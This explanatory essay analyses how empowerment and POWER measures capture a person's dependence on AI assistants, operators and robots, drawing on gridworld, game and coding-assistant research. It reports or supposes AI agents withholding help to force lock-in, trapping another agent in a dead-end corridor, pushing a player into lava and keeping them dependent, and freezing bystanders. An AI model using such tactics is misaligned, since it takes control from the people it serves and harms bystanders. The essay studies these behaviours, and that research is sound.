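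POWER can reproduce these results if the analyst assigns a reward of 1 to the outcome the person wants and 0 to all the others. The person's POWER is then 1 if she can reach that outcome and 0 if she cannot. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which even a dead end gets the maximum score because all the reward is there.

| Rewards used for POWER | Withdrawal gap in situation 1 | Withdrawal gap in situation 2 |
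|---|---|---|
| She wants only Portugal | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| She wants only Vietnam | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| She wants only to stop importing | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Neutral | 0.141 | 0.470 |

The neutral figures don't depend on what she wants. In situation 1 they overstate the exposure of a woman who wants Portugal, who has none, and understate it for a woman who is set on Vietnam.

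Most people's wants can be partly satisfied, so second-best outcomes limit what an intermediary can demand. Suppose that, before she pays for any tools, buying from Portugal would earn her €2,000 a month and buying from Vietnam €2,600, and that no other country would earn her more than €2,000. In situation 1 she buys from Vietnam. Without the assistant she would go back to buying from Portugal, so it is worth up to €600 a month to her. She already pays €400 for it, so the operator could raise the price by up to €200 before she would be better off leaving.

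In situation 2 she still buys from Vietnam, but losing the assistant would end her imports. The assistant is now worth up to €2,600 a month to her. She pays €500, so the operator could raise the price by up to €2,100. She gained nothing she wanted from the 16 extra countries, but the largest price rise she would accept is more than ten times what it was before.

Cook and Yamagishi's formula gives those same two sums, €200 and €2,100, for her dependence on the operator. So a withdrawal gap calculated from a person's actual payoffs, including costs, can come close to measuring dependence. The plain gap in bits cannot, because it leaves out which outcomes she wants, how much she wants them and what her alternatives cost.

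The gap also depends on what "without the assistant" means. If a competitor could take over her account in an afternoon and offer the same 32 outcomes, her fallback power would be 5 bits and the gap would be zero. If moving her records took three months, the gap would be 5 bits for those three months, and whether her business survived that long would depend on her savings.

### Could an assistant that never withdraws hold any power?

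One might accept these calculations and still deny that the assistant has power over the importer. Its objective is to keep her measured power high, and withdrawing in situation 2 would cut her power from 5 bits to 0. The assistant would therefore never withdraw, and a threat that everyone knows is empty overcomes no resistance. Greater dependence even seems to make her safer, since withdrawing would lower the assistant's objective by 5 bits in situation 2 and only 2 bits in situation 1.

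This is a serious objection, but "never" is too strong. An assistant that maximises her total power over many months could gain by withholding its help for a while. In situation 1, it might refuse to work until she moved her records into its format and gave up her own tools. During a month of refusal, she would have 2 bits instead of 4. Each month in situation 2 would then bring 1 bit more than before, so two months would make up the loss, and her total would be higher from then on than if the assistant had never refused. The objective rules out withholding only when withholding cannot lead to a higher score later.

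Even if this assistant would never withhold help, its operator could still retrain it to pursue a different objective, raise its price or switch it off, and the operator would collect the extra €2,100. Power then lies with whoever can do these things. That may be several parties, and the operator's decisions may not be final.

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order, received on June 12, required it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to both models. The company complied although it disagreed with the decision and said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model concerned. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*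 (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that the department later lifted the controls and access began to return on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order.

A customer who relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it whatever objective its developers had given the model. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could fall back on one of those. If Anthropic had closed a customer's account, the customer would have lost those models too. A person can therefore have different fallback power against the government, the operator and the assistant, so an analyst has to specify who is withdrawing what.

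Republican political philosophers hold that a person is unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if that power is never used. The standard example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. On the republican view he is still their master, and the remedy is to reduce his power or their dependency on him, since making him kinder would do neither. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this view to AI. Emerson took a similar view of unused power, though he was describing power rather than condemning it.

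The republican view gives the objection some limited support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the philosopher Philip Pettit does not accept self-restraint as a cure for domination, but he makes an exception for internal forces that disable the powerful party, as a deep-seated neurosis might. An objective that the assistant cannot change could be a limit of this kind. If the assistant cannot withhold its help, it is disabled and not merely well-meaning. The assistant would then not hold power over the importer, but the same reasoning would not apply to an operator who can change the objective.

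Critics such as Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that asking whether people are dominated is just an obscure way of asking how secure they are against interference. If they are right, the importer's problem is only as serious as the chance that somebody will interfere. That chance matters when she decides how much to spend on a backup, but it is a poor guide to what the operator could get out of her, just as the first lender's refusal rate was a poor guide to its power over the builder.

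### Withholding and demanding

A withdrawal gap can also exist where nobody holds any power. Suppose the importer runs the assistant on her own computer, from a downloaded copy that no one can revoke. If the disk fails and she has no backup, she drops from 32 outcomes to 1, just as she would if an operator closed her account. But nobody can bargain with her over the disk. Emerson located power in a party's ability to "grant or deny" what the other wants, so dependence-based power requires somebody who can withhold the help.

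It also requires a demand that this party could make. Emerson insisted that any practical measure of power must refer to changes in the weaker party's conduct that result from the stronger party's demands. By that standard, the June 2026 order revealed the government's power over Anthropic, because Anthropic did something it opposed. The order did not reveal power over Anthropic's customers, who lost two models, because the government asked nothing of them that they could have granted to get the models back. If they had received a message offering to restore their access in return for their customer lists, the number who sent the lists would have been evidence of power over them.

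A party that can withhold something may still be unable to make certain demands. In Emerson's example, a dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs that demand. If the dean used sanctions to make the professor polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. Emerson called power that others restrict in this way *authority*. A contract or a consumer law could restrict the operator similarly. For example, it could let the operator raise prices after 90 days' notice but forbid it to require the importer's customer data as a condition of service. Her withdrawal gap would still be 5 bits, but the operator could use it to demand less from her.

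Limits like these also help to answer an objection to the idea of potential power. Almost anyone could harm almost anyone else, so a theory that counted every such possibility would imply that domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination". One response is to count only what somebody could do without risking punishment from the people around them. On that view, an operator that would face a ruinous lawsuit for cutting the importer off has less power over her than one whose terms of service let it close any account without giving a reason.

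The weaker party can sometimes set the limits herself. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but only on her instructions, so his power over her is not arbitrary. The importer could likewise tell her assistant to hold any order above €10,000 until the next morning. If she wanted to place such an order at midnight, the assistant would make her wait. Both AI measures, taken over that one night, would show fewer options, although nobody had gained any power over her.

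## A robot companion and a two-agent gridworld: measures for more than one agent

The calculations so far have treated the assistant as part of the importer's surroundings. Researchers have extended both empowerment and POWER to a person and a machine that each take actions in the same world. These versions might measure the power that one holds over the other.

### Whose actions and whose sensors

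Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. They also require it to obey orders and protect its own existence, with the earlier laws taking priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, object that to follow these laws a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning people dispute even in court. They propose to capture the spirit of the laws with channels between actions and sensors, which need no language. They offer these as rules of thumb and do not claim that they form a complete ethics for robots.

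Ordinary empowerment joins an agent's actions to what its own sensors register later. *Transfer empowerment* joins one agent's actions to another agent's sensors:

transfer empowerment from X to Y = max over p(a) of I(A;S′), where A is X's action and S′ is what Y's sensors register afterwards

A person and a robot therefore make four possible channels.

| Channel | Whose actions | Whose later sensor readings | Role |
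|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Stands in for self-preservation (Third Law) |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Stands in for protecting the person (First Law) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Stands in for responding to the person (Second Law) |
| Robot-to-human transfer empowerment | The robot's | The person's | Not one of the three proposed; other researchers use it for game characters |

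The robot maximises whichever channel it is given by choosing its own actions. To raise human empowerment, for example, it calculates how much the person could do in the situation each possible next action would produce, then takes the action that would let the person do the most.

Salge and Polani's simulations map the empowerment score for every place the robot could stand in a room. In one room, a laser beam bars the person's way, but the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past, and low when the robot stands beside the person, in the way. The robot has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to pass.

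This map also shows the person's fallback power, which is her score when the robot is in a distant corner. The withdrawal gap is her score when the robot stands in the beam minus this fallback score. The robot's objective omits the gap, as did the objective of the importer's assistant. If the robot could also switch the laser off for good, and this let her walk just as far, the robot would have no reason to prefer it to standing in the beam. Yet only standing in the beam would let the robot's owner charge her for passing.

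In a second room, the robot shuts down whenever it comes within a set distance of the person. Its own empowerment is zero within that distance, so a robot that maximised only this score would keep away. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment would instead draw the robot towards a ring at the shutdown distance, where this measure is higher because the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani explain that control over something two agents share is a limited resource, so if the person fully controls where the robot is, the robot has no control over it.

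They then add a rule that the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment becomes high wherever there is a clear line of sight outside the shutdown zone. The robot's response only has to be consistent. A robot that always stepped left when the person stepped right would score just as well, because the person could learn the rule and use it to steer the robot.

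A person can control a robot and still depend on it. If she needs the robot to stay in the laser beam, being able to shut it down does not protect her, because doing so would leave her behind the beam. She would need to be able to make it stay. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment does not distinguish between the ability to stop the robot and the ability to keep it working.

Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because a robot that broke down or ignored the person would reduce what she could do later. A long horizon might also make the robot preserve skills she would need if it failed. However, they say their method currently suits interactions with immediate consequences, and the effects of a language fading over several years are far from immediate.

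### From the robot's actions to the person

Robot-to-human transfer empowerment seems closest to Emerson's subject, because it concerns what one party can do to another. To test this with the builder and his lender, suppose the builder has settled on one particular house. The lender can lend or refuse, so the builder either gets the house or stays where he is. With these two outcomes, the lender's channel to the builder has a capacity of 1 bit.

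If a second lender opens on the same terms, the builder gets the house whatever the first lender does, so the first lender's channel falls to 0 bits, as long as the description leaves out who financed the house. This measure therefore responds to alternatives, unlike the builder's own empowerment. It also counts what the lender could do, so a lender that never refuses scores as high as one that refuses often. Both features agree with Emerson's definition.

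Now suppose that the first lender also sends the builder one of eight calendars every Christmas, whether or not it lends to him. He can tell the calendars apart, so they add 3 bits. The lender's channel carries 4 bits when it has no competitor and 3 bits when it has one. Because the calendars account for most of the score, the lender keeps three quarters of its score even when a competitor means it can no longer stop him from getting his house.

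The channel counts every effect that the other party can distinguish, so it mixes harmless influence with the ability to withhold. An analyst could restrict the builder's "sensors" to whether he has his house, but would first have to know that he wants the house. Even then, the score would be 1 bit whether he would give almost anything for the house or hardly cares about it.

Salge and Polani note that if the person and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be identical. By the same reasoning, robot-to-human transfer empowerment would equal the robot's own empowerment, since both would relate the same actions to the same sensor readings. Transfer empowerment would then not distinguish the robot's influence over the person from its influence over objects such as furniture.

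Game researchers have used this channel to keep a computer-controlled character close to the player. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) built a companion for a simple dungeon game. Its objective weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, companion-to-player transfer empowerment at 0.3 and the companion's own empowerment at 0.2. The companion would have avoided a narrow corridor, where it had few possible moves, if it had maximised only its own empowerment, but with the transfer term it followed the player through.

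The companion also killed an enemy that was about to shoot the player. When enemies threatened both of them, it escaped first if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the player could not. The companion treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to keep out of the player's line of fire. The researchers corrected this by adding a "trust" rule that removed such fatal actions from its predictions.

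An enemy character can also use this channel against the player. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, gave a character a negative weight on the player's empowerment and positive weights on its own empowerment and on its influence over the player. When the character could push and heal, it pushed the player into lava and then healed the player just enough to prevent death, leaving the player too weak to get back to safe ground. The player was then almost completely dependent on the character, because they would live only as long as the healing continued. The transfer term, which measures the character's influence over the player, had a positive weight in both games, so we could not tell from a high value whether the character was protecting the player or holding them captive.

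These scenarios were illustrative. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, reports a larger test of 39,240 games on 120 maps, with a computer program as the player. The hostile setting lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. The companion's helpfulness may therefore have depended on the scenarios its designers chose.

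Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction for two reasons. The robot can adjust how it responds to a person, whereas in the other direction the person would have to adjust. They also do not want to give the robot an incentive to take control away from the person.

Another version of transfer empowerment leaves out sensors. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues, 2020) uses a channel from one agent's action to another agent's next action, to isolate the influence on the second agent's decision. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) trains teams of agents with a version of this kind, in which the channel runs from the other agents' actions to each agent's own.

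This is closer to Emerson's concern with the weaker party's conduct, but it doesn't distinguish an order from useful advice. A weather forecast that determines whether somebody takes an umbrella also carries up to 1 bit of information from the forecaster's action to the listener's, yet it involves no power in Emerson's sense because nobody resists it. To tell orders from advice, the measure would need to include what the person would rather have done.

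### Two agents that learn in turn

POWER is harder to extend because it averages the best that an agent could do, and when two agents share a world, the best plan for each depends on the other's plan. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo avoid this circularity by making the agents learn in a fixed order. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI. Harris and Suo assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human's plan seems fixed from the AI's perspective. The procedure has three steps.

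1. A moves at random. The researchers draw a reward function for H and train H to do as well as it can in these conditions. H stands for a person alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI.
2. They freeze H's policy, draw a reward function for A, and train A to do as well as it can against H's fixed behaviour.
3. They put the two trained agents together and calculate how much each can expect to collect. Averaging over many pairs of reward functions gives each agent's POWER.

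For H, the definition is

POWER of H(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average over pairs of reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R is H's reward function and V(s) is the discounted total that H can expect from state s when both agents follow the policies they have learned. The definition for A is the same with the roles exchanged. V is optimal for A, which has learned how H behaves. It is generally not optimal for H, which learned in a world where A moved at random and could probably do better if it learned again.

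Harris and Suo tried this on grids in which each agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each state is a pair of positions, one for each agent, so a three-by-three grid has 81 states. When the agents always had the same reward function, their POWER was identical in every state, giving a correlation of 1. When the reward functions were independent, the correlation was about −0.5, so H tended to have more POWER in states where A had less.

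Harris and Suo then used a maze with 31 open cells and 961 states. With independent goals, the correlation was about −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the agents compete over positions even though their goals are unrelated.

Much of the correlation between the agents' POWER comes from how the researchers assigned rewards. In these first experiments the agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other, but each *pair* of positions had its own random reward. H therefore faces a new set of rewards whenever A moves, and if A steers towards its own favourite pair, it will often take H away from the pairs that H would prefer. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, H's POWER would have depended only on H's position and A's only on A's, and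 the correlation across the 961 states would have been exactly zero. The assumption has some basis, since people often care about what a powerful AI system is doing, but it builds a conflict into the world before either agent learns anything.

The next experiments added a physical conflict by forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell, which left 930 states. Among short-sighted agents, the correlation rose from −0.54 to −0.45. Both agents now lost options when they stood side by side, which made their scores more alike. For instance, in one state where A stood next to H in a corridor, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640.

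Among far-sighted agents, the correlation fell from −0.32 to −0.45. A could now shut H inside the maze's dead-end corridor. H's POWER was relatively low when it was in the corridor and A was close enough to block the exit, and A's POWER was at its maximum in exactly those states. Harris and Suo noticed evidence of this tactic appearing fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They describe their results as existence proofs drawn from examples, so the results are weak evidence of how common such conflicts would be elsewhere.

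The blocked corridor is the clearest case in these experiments of one agent having power over another. Emerson counted the ability to hinder as well as the ability to help, and H has no other way out. The correlation doesn't reliably identify such cases because it summarises hundreds of states in one number. It was −0.45 both for far-sighted agents, when A gained by trapping H, and for short-sighted agents, when both did better at a distance.

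### Switching the AI agent to refusal

H's POWER depends on what A does, but a single value doesn't show how much H relies on A. When the two agents had identical goals on the small grid, H's POWER was 0.914 with H in the centre and A in a corner, and 0.921 with their positions swapped. H did slightly better when A had the freedom to move than when H did, because A was pursuing H's goal and had learned how H behaves. H's POWER was therefore higher in the arrangement where it stood to lose from A's departure.

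To measure reliance, an analyst would have to replace A's learned policy with a refusal and calculate H's POWER again. In a small invented example, H can settle in one place on its own side of a gate or in any of three places beyond it, and A controls the gate. As before, the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and H earns nothing while it waits. While H learns, A opens the gate at random, often enough that a patient H loses almost nothing by waiting. H therefore learns to wait at the gate whenever its best place lies beyond it, which is true for three quarters of the reward functions.

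| What A does | What H does | H's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the gate open | Takes the best of four places | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Keeps the gate shut | Learns again and settles on its own side | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Keeps the gate shut | Follows its old policy and often waits for ever | 1/4 × 4/5 = 0.20 |

The withdrawal gap is 0.30 if H can adapt and 0.60 if it can't. Harris and Suo's procedure freezes H's policy, so changing only A's policy would give 0.60. The 0.60 gap is like the importer's loss on the first morning without her assistant, and the 0.30 gap is like her loss after she has had time to reorganise.

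This kind of test would trace the loss to A, because nothing else in the world changes. But it would not show what A could demand for opening the gate, because an agent with a frozen policy cannot give in to a demand.

H's training also rules out some of the ways people come to depend on machines. In the comments on the work, a reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still protect themselves against each other if neither could see inside the other. One of the researchers replied that the model is of little use for this question, because A has all the relevant information about H's policy and H never considers that A exists. H therefore cannot choose to hand over a task that A does well, or keep a spare route open in case A stops.

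Another reader doubted that AI systems would outpace human learning so completely in the short term. The researcher agreed that the setting is a useful model of the long-run limit, "but not really so in the transient case". The importer is in the transient case because she is adapting her business to the assistant while its operator adapts the assistant to its customers.

Later work on empowerment has made a comparison between two machine policies part of the measure itself. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user while a bystander moves around the same five-by-five grid. They calculated the bystander's effective empowerment twice, first with an assistant that acted at random and then with the trained assistant. The loss is

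disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with each of two objectives. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued it, and 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise.

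A user's withdrawal gap could be calculated the same way, by subtracting her empowerment with an assistant that refuses to help from her empowerment with the trained assistant. The result would depend on what counts as refusing. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user gains nothing from it. This counts as a loss for the bystander because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. It would not count as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

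## Assistants trained to raise their user's empowerment

Most methods for building a helpful assistant have it infer a person's goal from their actions and then pursue that goal, which works badly if the inference is wrong. Since 2020, researchers have also trained assistants to raise the person's empowerment, reasoning that someone with more options can pursue whatever goal they have. The researchers rarely measured what the person could do alone, so it is hard to tell whether these assistants make people more dependent.

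### Clearing the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), describe someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. To favour clearing the hallway, they added a term to the reward from which the assistant learns:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

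The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

The first test used a grid where a simulated person heads straight for a goal but cannot move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move blocks but cannot see the goal. When four blocks trapped the person at the centre, the empowerment assistant got them to the goal in all 100 trials. A goal-inferring assistant did equally well when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. When it treated every cell as a possible goal, its success rate fell to 50%, because it sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowerment assistant was slower, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.6 for the goal-inferring assistant with two candidates.

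A block stays where the assistant leaves it, so the person could still walk out if the assistant then broke down. This kind of help raises fallback power as well as measured power.

In the next test, a copilot program helped continuously as it and a person jointly flew a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The copilot could override the person's commands. Computing empowerment during play would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the craft's final positions instead. This variance is a crude substitute because it could be high even if the craft drifted at random and did not respond to its controls, so that the pilot had no influence over where it ended up. It also doesn't separate the pilot's control from the copilot's, since both fly the same craft.

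Twenty people landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with a copilot trained without the extra term. They also rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When c was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering craft can still reach many places, while landing ends the flight, so training a copilot mainly to preserve options favors hovering over landing.

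Du and colleagues also tested imperfect simulated pilots without the copilot. One that usually repeated its last action landed 11.9% of the time alone and 37.3% with the empowerment copilot, a withdrawal gap of 25.4 percentage points. This pilot was a fixed program whose skill could not decline, so the gap shows how much the copilot helped but not whether it weakened the pilot. Another simulated pilot never touched the controls and still landed 9.7% of the time with the copilot, so some successes came from the copilot's own flying. The human participants had 25 practice rounds, but Du and colleagues give no landing rate for them and did not test anyone alone afterwards.

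### Full credit for obedience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a measure that would work in larger environments. They introduced effective empowerment, the version of the measure based on what people actually do, and added it up over time:

effective empowerment = average of the sum over t of γᵗ × I(person's action at step t; a later state)

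The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely. The person and the assistant follow their usual policies throughout.

For example, the importer tells her assistant each month to order from Portugal or Vietnam, and an observer sees where the shipment comes from.

| What happens | Information carried by her instruction |
|---|---|
| The assistant orders from Portugal whatever she says | 0 bits |
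| The assistant obeys, she names each country half the time, and her cousin could have placed the same order | 1 bit |
| The assistant obeys, she names each country half the time, and nobody else could have placed the order | 1 bit |
| The assistant obeys, but she names Portugal nine times in ten | 0.47 bits |

An assistant trained to raise its user's empowerment gets no reward for acting the same way whatever the user does, even if its actions happen to achieve what the user wanted. This discourages it from taking over. In the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant that Myers and colleagues trained waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to that pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

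But an assistant that obeys her gets the same score whether or not her cousin could have placed the order, even though, in Emerson's terms, she depends on the assistant much more if he couldn't. Effective empowerment therefore protects her against an assistant that makes her decisions for her, but not against becoming unable to carry out her own decisions without it, which would matter if the operator later closed her account.

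Her score also drops when she settles on a favourite supplier, because her instructions become easier to predict. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, put this more generally. They define *goal revelation* as how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens, and they prove that

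goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

If the person pursues each goal in a fixed way, the first two quantities are equal. Her actions then carry information only about which goal she has.

Using actual behaviour does avoid one serious failure. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person over the next three steps. One set can take her to any of four goals, and the other flips seven switches unrelated to the goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goal controls, she can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps or reach none, which gives 13 histories and only 3.7 bits. A robot maximising her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. But if she is pursuing one of the four goals,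 each equally likely, she has no reason to touch the switches, so her actual behaviour carries 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the goal controls.

Other failures remain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a system with two goals that delivers the one requested 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The user's behaviour carries 0.9 bits of information. If somebody rewires the system so that each request brings the other goal, her behaviour still carries 0.9 bits, although she never gets what she asked for. An importer who received Vietnamese goods whenever she ordered Portuguese ones might learn to swap her orders, but her score would have been just as high before she noticed.

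Myers and colleagues train an assistant with this objective by having neural networks estimate the probability of a future state, once given the person's action and once without it. The reward is the logarithm of the first estimate divided by the second. With the obedient assistant, asking for Portugal raises the probability of a Portuguese shipment from 1/2 to 1, so the reward is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With the assistant that always orders from Portugal, the probability is 1 whatever the person asks for, so the reward is log₂ 1, or 0.

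In their tests, this method matched Du and colleagues' on a grid with two movable blocks. With five, seven and ten blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant moving at random. In Overcooked's Cramped Room layout, the new assistant's team scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant, 39.2 for one that inferred the person's reward and 5.1 for the older empowerment method. Its lead over a random assistant was smaller in two other layouts (72.0 against 59.4, and 8.4 against 6.0).

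All the people in these experiments were simulated. Myers and colleagues did not report how the partner did without an assistant, and the random assistant is a poor substitute for that comparison because it can get in the partner's way in a small kitchen. They prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward if her possible goals are spread evenly over the states. She earns that reward while working with the assistant, so the theorem doesn't show what she would earn after it left.

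### A coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer

Language models made it possible to try the idea on everyday work. Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a coding assistant that suggests text as someone types. The programmer can accept or reject each suggestion. Their method, called Empower, decides how much the assistant should write before it stops. (Empowerment can also describe the model itself. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to evaluate what such agents can do, and Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to raise its own empowerment would produce a power-seeking agent.)

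The argument behind Empower has three steps.

1. The programmer's next piece of text cannot carry more information about the later program than there was uncertainty about that text. Its entropy is therefore an upper limit on its effective empowerment.
2. A language model can estimate this uncertainty from how surprising it finds the text that came next.
3. If the model finds the text very predictable, the programmer would have had little influence by writing it, so the assistant may write it instead.

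Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by another language model. They trained it to continue a partial solution while the text remained predictable and then stop. The training required no ratings from people.

Predictable text must carry little information, but text that is hard to predict can also be unimportant, as when a programmer picks an arbitrary name for a variable. Leaving such choices to the programmer only wastes a little time.

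A greater difficulty is that a language model can easily predict text that the person who needs it could not write. Most lines of a customs declaration, for example, may follow from the invoice and the rules, but the importer could not write them herself. An assistant trained this way would fill in the form, and her loss of influence, as the objective measures it, would be close to zero. A better language model would find more of her work predictable, so the assistant would do more of it at the same threshold.

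Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with larger language models simulating the programmer. Empower produced a higher success rate than every alternative in all six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer. The original abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained to imitate the programmer's next words, but that is roughly the gain in the most favourable pairing, from 9.7% to 28.2% of problems solved. The other five pairings gained between 31% and 151% over the same kind of baseline. The abstract of the later conference version omits the 192% figure. The published results do not show how the simulated programmers did without an assistant.

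The 18 people in the user study each got one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

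Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant (p = 0.015). Eleven thought its suggestions were more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, or roughly 17. The other assistant made about 333 per person, of which people accepted 6.2%, or roughly 21. People also deleted less of what they had accepted from the Empower assistant.

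In their summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues describe these as the first results showing that an AI assistant can be trained to empower the person it works with in a real setting. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that people preferred an assistant that interrupted them less. Preference is weak evidence about longer-term effects, since *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. But in the coding study, people preferred the assistant that did less for them, so the assistant they preferred may also have left them more independent.

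Ellis and colleagues report no results from the 25 minutes of solo work. Those results could not have shown a loss of skill, because participants worked alone only before they got help. Empower may well preserve some skills, since the programmer keeps writing the parts that a model cannot predict, but the study doesn't show whether it does.

### Bystanders

Myers and colleagues assumed a single human and warned that developers must think carefully about whose empowerment they raise. Someone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to handicap political opponents. The bystander experiments by Yang and colleagues show that an assistant can also reduce other people's control without anyone intending it.

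Yang and colleagues' software, Disempower-Grid, generates the grids and varies where the walls and movable boxes are. Each human heads for their own goal, and reaching it doesn't stop the other from reaching theirs. The assistant is rewarded only for helping the user. The researchers measure the bystander's loss by comparison with an assistant that moves at random.

They prove that the bystander must lose empowerment under certain conditions. Some of the assistant's possible actions are trade-offs, which raise the user's empowerment by at least a certain amount and lower the bystander's by at least another. If the trained assistant chooses trade-offs sufficiently more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, five extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's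 empowerment by 0.2 bits produce a loss of 1 bit. If the bystander gains at most 0.6 bits in other ways, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits.

The theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, which already include the losses. It still helps separate the opportunities in a layout from the assistant's choices. For example, two assistants in the same room may have the same chances to block a bystander, even if only one of them takes those chances.

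The experiments bear this out. Each percentage below is the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

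The two objectives gave similar rates, with no significant differences, when the assistant had to walk up to the boxes, but the choice of objective mattered a great deal once it could move boxes from anywhere. More capable empowerment assistants also did less collateral damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to pick one that hurts the bystander.

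These percentages count layouts and do not show how much the bystander lost. If any shortfall counted as a loss, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would also produce losses in about half of the layouts. The 96% is far above that level, but most of the other figures are not, and the 27% and 31% are below it.

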